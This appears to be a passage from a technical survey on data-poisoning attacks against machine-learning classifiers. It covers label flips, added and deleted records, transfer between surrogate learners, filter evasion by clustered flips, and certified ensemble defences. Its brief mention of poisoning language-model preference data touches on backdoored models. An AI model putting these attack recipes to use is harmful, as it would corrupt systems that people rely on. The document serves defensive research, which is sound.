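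A made-up example with one feature shows how this could produce the asymmetry. The positive class has 28 records with a feature value of 1 and 22 with a value of 5, and the negative class has 28 at −1 and 22 at −5. The attacker is allowed to flip 30 of the 100 labels.

To attack a linear classifier, the attacker flips 15 labels at 5 and 15 at −5. The records now labelled positive are 28 at 1, seven at 5 and 15 at −5, which average −0.24, and the records labelled negative average 0.24. The two averages have swapped sides, so a linear classifier through the origin now gets every record wrong. As in the earlier example with one feature, the SVM, logistic regression and least squares all reverse. Naive Bayes does too if it describes each class by its average and spread.

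Another learner takes a separate vote at each of the four positions. After the same flips, false labels outnumber true ones by 15 to 7 at both 5 and −5, so this learner gets the 44 records there wrong and the other 56 right.

An attacker who tunes the flips on the local learner would instead flip 15 labels at 1 and 15 at −1. This creates a false majority of 15 to 13 at each value, so the learner misclassifies 56 records. But the average of the records labelled positive is still 2.16, so the linear classifier and naive Bayes get every record right.

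| Flips tuned on | Accuracy of linear classifier and naive Bayes | Accuracy of local learner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0% | 56% |
| Local learner | 100% | 44% |

An RBF SVM falls between the two, because nearby records influence its predictions more than distant ones. The example is consistent with the Skin results and the large losses of naive Bayes. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the experiments, where the data have more features and the flips may have followed other patterns.

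### The nearest-neighbour results may be an artefact

The accuracy of nearest neighbours seems unaffected by the choice of surrogate. Across the three data sets, 14 of its 15 accuracies are between 69% and 71%, and the other is 75%, on Skin with the polynomial surrogate. The same attacks left the linear SVM with accuracies from 40% to 94%.

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would produce this pattern if the researchers scored it on its own training records. The closest stored record to a training record is normally that record itself, so the classifier returns its stored label. If the attacker flips 30% of the labels, the classifier gets those records wrong and scores 70%, whichever labels the attacker chooses.

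The experimental setup makes this explanation likely. Zhao and colleagues don't specify the test records for the matrices, but to evaluate attacks on overall accuracy, they define the test set as the original training records with their labels reversed, so a higher score means a more successful attack. Their graph of SVM accuracy at different budgets also uses the training set. The accuracies in the matrices evidently use the true labels, because Zhao and colleagues interpret 94% as a sign that the attack had almost no effect.

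Zhao and colleagues trained nearest neighbours, the tree and naive Bayes with the default settings of MATLAB R2016b. An older MATLAB function for nearest neighbours uses one neighbour by default, according to an answer in MathWorks' *knn classifier function in matlab* (2012). GNU Octave, a free program similar to MATLAB, has an equivalent of MATLAB's newer function that also defaults to one neighbour. According to MathWorks' *ClassificationKNN*, the newer MATLAB classifier stores its training data and can classify those records again. It is plausible, but not confirmed, that they scored a one-neighbour classifier on records it had already stored.

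Testing on new records would be unlikely to give 70% so consistently. Suppose a one-neighbour classifier gets 80% of new records right when its stored labels are clean. If 30% of those labels are then flipped, independently of its existing mistakes, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. To score about 70% on all three data sets, it would need to be almost perfect on clean data each time. The result would also depend on how many new records were closest to a flipped one.

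The score can differ slightly from 70% even on training records. If two records have identical features but different labels, the classifier may return the other record's label. The attacker may also have flipped fewer labels than the budget allowed, which would raise the score. Either could explain the 75% on Skin.

The same doubt applies in part to the decision tree. A tree that keeps splitting until it fits every training label would also score 70% on its training records. Twelve of the tree's 15 accuracies are between 66% and 71%, so they may mostly reflect how closely it fitted the false labels. This problem affects the linear models much less, because a flat boundary can't fit hundreds of scattered false labels.

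Zhao and colleagues conclude that on Spambase, attacks tuned on linear models transferred significantly better to trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes than attacks tuned on kernel SVMs. Only the naive Bayes results support this. Naive Bayes had an accuracy of 33% to 36% under attacks tuned on linear models, and 61% and 78% under attacks tuned on the two kernel SVMs. The tree's accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% whichever model the attack was tuned on, and nearest neighbours stayed between 69% and 71%.

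Rerunning the matrices with separate test records, a clean baseline and random flips would show how much of the apparent resistance is real. The recent poisoning experiments by Khan and Abusaqer, by Moreira Costa and colleagues, and in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* don't settle the question, because none of them tested poison tuned on one learner against another. Other researchers may have repeated the comparison since 2017.

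### Adding records instead of flipping labels

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) studied an attacker who adds records and adjusts their features. It used logistic regression, a neural network with ten hidden units, and Adaline, a linear classifier that minimises squared error. Each served as a surrogate for the other two.

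The shortcut used to tune poison on logistic regression doesn't work on the neural network. Instead, they ran a limited number of training steps, then traced the steps backwards to calculate how a small change in a poisoned record would have altered the final weights. Storing every intermediate set of weights would take too much memory, so they recomputed the earlier weights by undoing each update in turn.

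Muñoz-González and colleagues tested an attacker who could add up to 20 records to a training set of 100. The attacker copied training records, gave the copies the wrong label, and changed their features to raise the error on 400 validation records. The researchers ran the attack on ten random splits of Spambase and of a data set of 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs.

In white-box attacks on Spambase, the two linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30% when poison made up 15% of the training data. The neural network's error rose to as much as 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

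Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison tuned on one linear classifier did nearly as much damage to the other. It did less damage to the neural network, but the effect was still noticeable. Poison tuned on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The results agree with Zhao and colleagues' in both directions, even though one attack flipped labels and the other added records.

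In a small image experiment by Muñoz-González and colleagues, poison didn't transfer in either direction between logistic regression and a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. They trained both to distinguish the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6, using 1,000 training images plus ten poisoned ones. White-box poison built against logistic regression raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, while random false labels raised it only to 2.1%. The same poison had no effect on the convolutional network. Poison tuned on the convolutional network harmed logistic regression about as little as random false labels did.

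The budget was too small to show whether the convolutional network resists transferred poison in particular, because even the white-box attack raised the network's error only slightly and not by a statistically significant amount. Poison tuned on the network looked almost identical to the original images. Muñoz-González and colleagues think such small changes were irrelevant to logistic regression, which would explain why only the false labels had any effect.

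These results suggest that a linear surrogate is a reasonable choice against an unknown victim, but it does not always work. In later digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, poison tuned on linear models could badly damage other linear models while barely affecting random forests.

### One recipe for three kinds of learner

An attack method can work on many learners even if the poison it produces doesn't transfer between them. For example, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) developed a targeted attack called StingRay. They used the same general recipe against a convolutional network, linear SVMs and a random forest, but made new poison for each system.

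The attacker picks a target input and the wrong label it should receive. They look for a training record that already has this label and resembles the target, and copy some of the target's features into it. They keep the altered record if it does little harm to the surrogate's other predictions. They then retrain the surrogate and repeat the process until it misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. The attacker doesn't choose the labels of the poisoned records, so the changes must be small enough that each record keeps its original label.

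For example, an attacker who wants an Android malware detector to accept a malicious app can add some of that app's permissions to harmless apps. The detector then learns to associate those permissions with harmless software. In the malware experiments, each poisoned app received ten of the target's features.

Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on four systems. The table shows their results for attackers with full knowledge.

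| Task | Learner | Successful attacks | Average poisoned records | Maximum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Convolutional network | 70% | 16 | 64 |
| Detecting Android malware | Linear SVM | 50% | 77 | 425 |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | Linear SVM | 6% | 7 | 20 |
| Predicting data breaches at organisations | Random forest | 34% | 18 | 50 |

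Overall performance fell by at most 3% of its original level in each of the four systems, so the attack changed the chosen predictions without making the classifiers noticeably worse.

The success rates can't be used to rank the learners by vulnerability. The rates for the two linear SVMs, 50% and 6%, differ largely because the attackers controlled different features. To poison the exploit predictor, an attacker could post tweets about existing software flaws but couldn't change the flaws' entries in public databases. The forest's 34% combines results for two kinds of attacker. The one who could manipulate fewer features succeeded in 5% of cases, and the other in 63%. The share of the training data involved also differed. The 425 apps were 0.5% of the malware training set, while 50 organisations were about 4.4% of the breach predictor's.

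Suciu and colleagues also introduced the poison differently in the two attacks. They retrained the malware detector from scratch on the poisoned data, but updated an already trained image network with small batches of clean and poisoned images. A few poisoned images can make up much of such a batch, so the 16 records in the image attack may have had more influence than one would expect from so few.

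In some experiments, the surrogate differed from the victim but belonged to the same family. On the photographs, the success rate was 65% when the surrogate had one hidden layer fewer than the victim, and 67% when its fully connected layers had half as many neurons. On the malware data, the success rate was 33% when the surrogate was a linear model trained by a different method, and 35% when it was an SVM with default settings.

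The drop from 50% on the malware data occurred partly because the attacker in these tests released the poison only if it had worked on the surrogate. With the default SVM, 48% of attacks would have succeeded if the attacker had released all of them, almost as many as with full knowledge. The poison had therefore lost little of its effect, but results on the surrogate were a poor predictor of when it would work.

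For this linear malware detector, a surrogate with many features missing was far less useful to the attacker than one with the right features and somewhat different settings. The attacker succeeded in 12% of cases with access to 60% of the detector's features, and in 3% with access to 20%. Releasing all the poison would have raised the 12% only to 13%. Suciu and colleagues didn't test poison made for the forest on an SVM, or the reverse, so we can't tell from their results whether StingRay's poison crosses between families.

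### Deleting records near the target

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who can only delete training records. The attacker again aims to change the prediction for one input, and may delete at most the square root of the number of training records. With 400 records, this allows 20 deletions, or 5% of the data.

One version of the attack uses a model to choose which records to delete. It starts with random sets of records, combines and alters the best ones, and keeps those whose deletion makes the model most likely to mislabel the target. Another version deletes the records closest to the target that don't already have the label the attacker wants. It needs no surrogate model unless the victim is a deep network, in which case the attacker uses another network to measure similarity.

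The simple version ignores the learning algorithm, so using it against several learners tests how widely one rule works. The table gives success rates on artificial data with two classes of points, each clustered around a centre.

| Victim | Deletions tuned on the victim | Closest records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Linear SVM | 87% | 48% |
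| Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable to the simple version, and naive Bayes was the least. Removing records of the correct class near the target can leave a region where most labels belong to the other class, which a tree can separate with a few splits. The deletions have much less effect on class averages. Suppose a negative and a positive class, with 200 records each, have averages of −3 and 3 on one feature, and the attacker deletes 20 positive records at 1. The positive average rises from 3 to about 3.22, so the midpoint between the classes moves only from 0 to 0.11. A classifier that relies on these averages would still put a target at 1 in the positive class.

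Naive Bayes was therefore fairly safe from local deletions on this data, but on pairs of handwritten digits, deleting the closest records fooled it 80% of the time. It was also among the worst affected by the label flips that Zhao and colleagues tuned on linear models.

Tuning the deletions on the wrong model could be worse than not tuning them at all. For pairs of digits, deletions tuned on the victim fooled a neural network every time. The success rate fell to 27% when the attacker tuned them on a network with half as many neurons in each hidden layer, below the 45% for the untuned attack of deleting the closest records. For a linear SVM, the rate fell from 82% to 15% when the attacker tuned the deletions on a polynomial SVM. Barash and colleagues list one tuned attack between different families, in which deletions chosen with naive Bayes fooled a decision tree in 44% of cases on three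 digits.

Deep networks were harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, with 250 training images per class, the attacker used GoogLeNet to find the training images most similar to the target. Deleting those images worked in 14%, 15% and 25% of cases against three other network designs. Barash and colleagues compare the two lower rates, for VGG11 and MobileNetV2, with an average of 8.5% in an earlier benchmark of poisoning attacks on the same two networks.

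The main results tables list only the leading results, so the rates may overstate what an attacker could usually expect. Most of the figures for simple learners also come from training sets of 400 records. Whether 20 deletions are enough depends on how many correctly labelled records surround the target, and larger training sets usually have more.

Barash and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why deletions can work on very different learners. Suppose the attacker deletes every record with the target's correct label in a region around the target, leaving only records with the label the attacker wants. If the remaining records in the region make up a larger share of the data than the learner's total error, the learner must classify some of them correctly. For instance, if they make up 5% of the data and the learner misclassifies at most 2%, it must give the attacker's label to records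 in the region that make up at least 3% of the data. The argument applies to any learner with such an error bound, whatever its algorithm. It doesn't guarantee that the target itself will be misclassified, and clearing a large enough region may take many more deletions than the budget allows.

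## What to assume when the attacker's chosen learner is unknown

A defender usually has to choose a learner without knowing which surrogate an attacker will use. A cautious defender can pick the learner with the highest accuracy against the surrogate that harms it most. Another option is to pick the learner with the highest average accuracy across the surrogates an attacker might choose. The two rules can favour different learners, and both depend on the defender having tested the right surrogates. Some defences have a guarantee that holds for every surrogate, but they often reduce accuracy a lot.

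### The worst surrogate and the average surrogate

Zhao and colleagues published matrices for label flips that can be used to compare the two rules. The table gives each victim's lowest and average accuracy across the five surrogates, with up to 30% of the training labels flipped.

| Victim | Australian, worst | Spambase, worst | Skin, worst | Australian, average | Spambase, average | Skin, average |
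|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 40% | 45% | 46% | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 53% | 47% | 52% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Least-squares SVM | 25% | 48% | 51% | 48% | 60% | 65% |
| Polynomial SVM | 53% | 62% | 50% | 61% | 70% | 63% |
| RBF SVM | 49% | 54% | 38% | 54% | 63% | 59% |
| Naive Bayes | 33% | 33% | 45% | 39% | 49% | 52% |

The table leaves out nearest neighbours and decision trees. Nearest neighbours would rank first on all three data sets, with worst accuracies of 69% or 70%, but it was probably scored on training records whose labels it had memorised. The decision tree's figures may have the same problem.

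No learner has the best worst-case performance on every data set. Logistic regression and the polynomial SVM tie for best on the Australian credit data, the polynomial SVM does best on Spambase, and logistic regression does best on Skin. The RBF SVM ranked second on Spambase but last on Skin, so a ranking from one data set can mislead a defender working with another.

On Skin, the two rules lead to different choices. The linear SVM has the highest average accuracy, 69%, because flips tuned on the two kernel SVMs barely affected it. But its accuracy fell to 46% under flips tuned on the least-squares SVM, while logistic regression never fell below 52%.

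The average also depends on how likely the defender thinks each surrogate is. The table weights all five equally, although attackers who have read Zhao and colleagues' paper would prefer a linear one. If the average includes only the three linear surrogates, the RBF SVM becomes the best choice on Skin, with 61% accuracy. However, it also has the lowest worst-case accuracy there, 38%, which occurs when the flips are tuned on another RBF SVM.

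The average is a reasonable guide when a defender has good evidence about which surrogates attackers use. The worst case is safer when an attacker can train copies of several likely victims, try different surrogates on them and keep the most harmful flips. Even then, the figures cover only five surrogates and one search method, so a better attack could lower any of them.

At this budget, choosing well gains the defender little. The best worst-case accuracy on Skin is only two percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

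### Keeping the learner secret

Keeping the classifier secret helps if it leads the attacker to choose a poor surrogate. On the Skin dataset, for example, flips tuned on an RBF SVM would do almost no harm to a linear SVM.

A better-informed attacker loses much less damage by not knowing the victim's learner. Suppose the attacker knows only that the victim is one of the six learners in the table, all equally likely, and picks the surrogate that does the most damage on average. On Skin, that surrogate is the least-squares SVM, and its flips leave the six victims with accuracies between 46% and 52%. An attacker who knew the victim could have done 8 points more damage to the RBF SVM and 1 point more to naive Bayes, but no more to the other four.

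Secrecy raises average accuracy across the six victims from about 42% to 48% on the Australian data, but by only half a point on Spambase and one and a half points on Skin. This calculation assumes the attacker already knows which surrogate works best. They could estimate that by running the same experiment on their own copies.

Keeping the type of learner secret might have mattered more in other attacks. Barash and colleagues' deletions worked far less often when tuned on the wrong kind of SVM. Hiding some of the features can also help, as it did against Suciu and colleagues' attack on a malware detector.

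The main objection to relying on secrecy is that a defender can't tell whether an attacker has already learned the secret. Amazon named its algorithm in public documentation, and Papernot and colleagues' attack worked without that information. A defender can still withhold details that nobody else needs, but shouldn't assume the attacker doesn't know them.

### Choosing a sturdier learner

Strong regularisation limits how much a few false records can change some models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a few flipped labels easily swayed weakly regularised kernel regression models, even when each had many training records. They could prove that strongly regularised models withstood many more flips.

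A defender who tests only one surrogate can overestimate the improvement. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, poisoning data tuned on logistic regression did far more damage to a strongly regularised SVM than poisoning data tuned on the SVM itself.

More robust models can also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking, as the strongly regularised neural network did on the DREBIN malware data. The defender has these extra mistakes every day but benefits from the robustness only during an attack.

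Suppose learner A has 95% accuracy on clean data and 60% under attack, while learner B has 90% and 75%. If p is the share of the time the system is under attack, A's expected accuracy is 95 − 35p and B's is 90 − 15p, so B is better on average only if p is above 25%. A defender who cares only about the worst case would choose B however rare attacks are, which makes sense if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

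Zhao and colleagues' matrices don't include accuracy on clean data, so they aren't enough to settle this trade-off. The polynomial SVM's good result on Spambase may have come with lower accuracy on clean data.

### Cleaning the data before training

A defender can also try to remove or correct false records before training. Some filters use only the records, so the defender doesn't have to guess which surrogate the attacker used. In Calzavara and colleagues' tests on poisoned forests, relabelling records to match their neighbours repaired most of the damage on the breast cancer data but much less of it on Musk2.

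Zhao and colleagues point out that most cleaning methods need a set of records with trustworthy labels, which is expensive when experts have to provide them. They suggest two clues for finding false labels without such a set. In their example, the flipped records were mostly extreme, and they formed two clusters, so a defender who finds one false label could check the records around it. They don't report testing how well this would work.

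An attacker who knows the filter can design poisoned records that pass it. Suppose the filter removes any record whose label differs from those of most of its five nearest neighbours. It would remove a single record with a flipped label if the records around it were labelled correctly. But if the attacker flips the labels of six records that are one another's nearest neighbours, each has five neighbours with the same false label, and the filter keeps all six. It may also remove correctly labelled records at the edge of the cluster.

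Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that data cleaning often relies on rules of thumb that have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Their evidence includes research by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang on poisoning attacks designed to withstand cleaning. A filter's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

Filters also miss some false records and remove some honest ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are false, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly removing 2% of the honest ones. It removes 80 false records and 198 honest ones. Those honest records are likely to be unusual cases that the learner has few examples of. The 20 remaining false records could still be enough for a targeted attack, since two or three can change a nearest-neighbour prediction. Cleaning helps remove careless attacks and accidental errors, but it doesn't put a limit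 on what a careful attacker can do.

### Mixing learners in an ensemble

An attack on an ensemble of different learners that vote has to mislead several of them at once to succeed. How much the ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes.

Suppose three learners decide by majority vote in a task with two classes, and an attack makes each of them wrong on 30% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 21.6% of inputs, so voting helps. If all three fail on the same inputs, the error stays at 30%. If an attacker could make exactly two fail on each affected input, the error of the vote would rise to 45%, worse than any single learner's.

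Because attacks transfer, different types of learner are likely to make the same mistakes. When Papernot and colleagues combined five types by vote, the vote still misclassified 44.14% of the images tuned on logistic regression. That was an evasion attack, but poisoning can also damage many types at once. On Skin, the label flips tuned on the least-squares SVM left no learner in the table with accuracy above 52%, so a vote among them would have had no reliable member. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such a vote, and its accuracy can't be calculated from the learners' separate accuracies.

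A mixed ensemble's main weakness against poisoning is that its members usually all train on the same records, so one false record can influence every vote. A defender can prevent this by training each member on different records, and can then count how many votes a given number of false records could change.

### Counting the votes that an attacker can change

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) derived one from an ensemble whose members share no training records.

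1. Assign each record to one of k groups using a calculation that depends only on that record. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number.
2. Train one model on each group. Fix the order of the records and the random starting values, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and output the class with the most votes.

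The first step assigns each record to a group based only on the record itself, so adding or removing a record changes one group and affects at most one vote. If the defender assigned records by their position in a list, an attacker could insert one record at the top and move every later record into a different group.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "spam". Each vote the attacker switches moves from the majority to the minority, so the gap of 40 shrinks by two. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 49, and the message is still classified as spam. After 20 it is 50 to 50. If ties count against the defender, altering up to 19 records cannot change the result, provided each altered record affects only one model.

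That condition holds for added and deleted records, and for flipped labels if the defender assigns records to groups without using their labels. An attacker who can edit a record freely may move it to a different group, which changes both the group it left and the group it joined. Levine and Feizi count this as two changes, so the same 70–30 vote guarantees safety against only 9 edited records.

With more than two classes, the same count uses the gap between the winner and the runner-up. For k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes, even when the vote is unanimous.

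The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the vote of every model whose group they touch. It therefore covers poison tuned on an SVM, a neural network or the ensemble itself, and poison from methods that nobody has invented yet. The defender doesn't need to know the surrogate, and publishing the learner and its settings doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The defender doesn't need a clean training set either. If the vote on the current data is 70 to 30 and at most 19 records are false additions, removing them would not change the result. The ensemble would therefore have made the same prediction from clean data.

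A certified prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the poison didn't cause it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated budget. The guarantee also doesn't cover evasion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) extends it to backdoors only by assuming that the attacker's pattern would not fool the model without poisoned training data.

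### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Using more models allows a larger guarantee, but each model then learns from fewer records. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The certified budget is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still correctly classified with a certificate.

| Data set | Changes covered | Models | Certified budget | Accuracy on clean data | Average accuracy of one model |
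|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Added or removed records | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | Added or removed records | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| Traffic signs | Added or removed records | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | Added or removed records | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed records | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed records | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
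| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |

On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on 20 images each were right about half the time on average, but their vote was right 93% of the time. Half of the test images were provably safe against 509 changes to the training set, or 0.85% of it. On CIFAR-10, a much harder task, moving from 50 models to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guaranteed protection, because the individual models became too weak to produce clear majorities.

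The CIFAR-10 guarantee against added records covers only nine changes among 50,000 records, and the ensemble that provides it scores only about 70% without any attack. An ordinary network did better than that in Suya and colleagues' tests, even with 3% poison. A defender worried only about overall accuracy would therefore do better with the ordinary network, at least against the attacks in those tests. The ensemble makes more sense for a defender who needs proof that a few records didn't determine a particular prediction.

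Label flips are much easier to guard against because the defender can still trust the images. Levine and Feizi first trained a network to extract features from all the images without labels, then divided only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, half of the test images were safe against 392 flips, and the ensemble was still 89% accurate. This guarantee fails if the attacker can also alter or add images.

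Wang and Feizi found that training many models need not take longer than training one. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, they made each network narrower as they added more. The computation a wide network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so 16 networks a quarter as wide should need about as much as the original. In practice, the 16 networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, and the single large one took 5.3. But the 16 networks were slower to classify the 50,000 validation images, taking 119.4 seconds instead of 14.8 with small batches and 77.9 instead of 13.6 with larger ones.

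They also found that dividing the size of the training set by the number of records needed to learn the task gives a practical guide to how many models a defender can use before accuracy suffers. This is the same N/n that appears in the lethal dose conjecture. Tasks with few labelled records therefore leave little room for splitting the data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter both the labels and the links between records in a network. Because labels and links are scarce, the defence is typically limited to about ten groups, and with so few it can guarantee hardly any predictions against even one false label or link.

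An ensemble may withstand far more changes than its vote count can guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack on language models that manipulated 10% of the preference data (records of which of several answers people prefer). An ensemble of 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.49% in one case and from 9.08% to zero in another. With 20 models, the vote count could never guarantee safety against more than ten changes. The extra protection worked against the attack tested, but the defender again has no proof that it would work against a different one.

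### Guarantees from fewer models

In the basic count, one false record is always enough to switch a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. To improve on this, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes reusing each record in several models in a planned pattern. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many label flips each model can withstand and add this to the count.

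Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The attacker has to switch three votes to produce a tie, so the basic count guarantees safety against two flips. If changing the vote of any majority model takes at least 20 flips in its own group, changing three takes at least 60. The guarantee then rises to 59 flips for the same models and data.

With this method, strongly regularised kernel regression did not need heavy splitting. The median guarantee fell from 219 flips with ten models to 173 with 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and from 356 flips with 12 models to 82 with 1,200 on MNIST. With weak regularisation, the guarantee rose with more models, because a few flips could change each model's vote, so only a large number of models gave protection.

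The 219 flips are still fewer than the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified on the same data set with 1,000 models of a different kind. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use a more lenient measure than Levine and Feizi, because they take the median over correctly classified images only. The newer method makes much better use of a small ensemble, but it doesn't raise the highest certified budget.

In several of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model kept close to 80% certified accuracy at a budget where the best ensemble had none. So when a defender can calculate a good certificate for one model, splitting the data is not always the best protection against label flips.

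These certificates are less general than Levine and Feizi's because they cover only label flips and require a way to calculate how many flips each model can withstand. For ordinary networks, the only methods available give weaker guarantees. The defender also has to regularise the kernel SVMs very strongly, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. Calculating the certificate took about 5 seconds to 2 minutes per image on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of models.

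### Testing a system against several surrogates

Most deployed classifiers have no certificate, so their developers have to test them with actual attacks. Cinà and colleagues recommend white-box attacks for evaluating defences because these attacks allow a worst-case analysis, but a white-box attack alone can miss the worst case. Zhao and colleagues' matrices include 15 combinations of data set and victim for which they also ran a white-box attack. In seven of them, flips tuned on another learner did more damage, by as much as 14 percentage points.

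A test should include the victim's own algorithm and several others as surrogates. Logistic regression and a least-squares classifier, each with weak and strong regularisation, are good candidates because they are quick to train and have worked well as surrogates in earlier experiments. At least one surrogate should rely on local patterns, as an RBF SVM does, since label flips tuned on linear models may miss weaknesses that come from relying on such patterns. The tester should run each search from several starting points because a single run can stall. Training some surrogates on the victim's records and others on separate data would show how much the attacker gains from seeing the training set.

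The tester also needs baseline accuracy without an attack and after random changes of the same size. The attack budget should match what an outsider could do, such as creating accounts that report spam. The test should cover several budgets because the ranking of learners can change with the budget.

The test labels must be clean, and the test records must not appear in the training set. Clean labels are hard to ensure when they come from users. Suppose an attacker mislabels every record in a region that holds 10% of the inputs, and the same false labels enter both the training and the test data. A model that learns these labels perfectly scores 100% on the test but is wrong on 10% of all inputs. Experts may therefore have to check a sample of the test labels by hand. With 1,000 checked records and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

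The main result should be the lowest accuracy that any surrogate produced, reported with the surrogate's name and the attack budget. An average would hide the attack that a determined outsider would choose. The lowest of many results is low partly by chance, so the tester should select the attack on one set of clean records and measure its damage on another.

Even the worst result of a thorough test shows only that accuracy can fall at least that far. A certificate proves a minimum accuracy for a given number of changes. Suppose the strongest attack found with nine added records leaves a classifier at 68%, and its certified accuracy for nine changes is 50%. The lowest accuracy that any attacker could cause on those test records with that budget is then between 50% and 68%. A better attack or a better proof would narrow this range.
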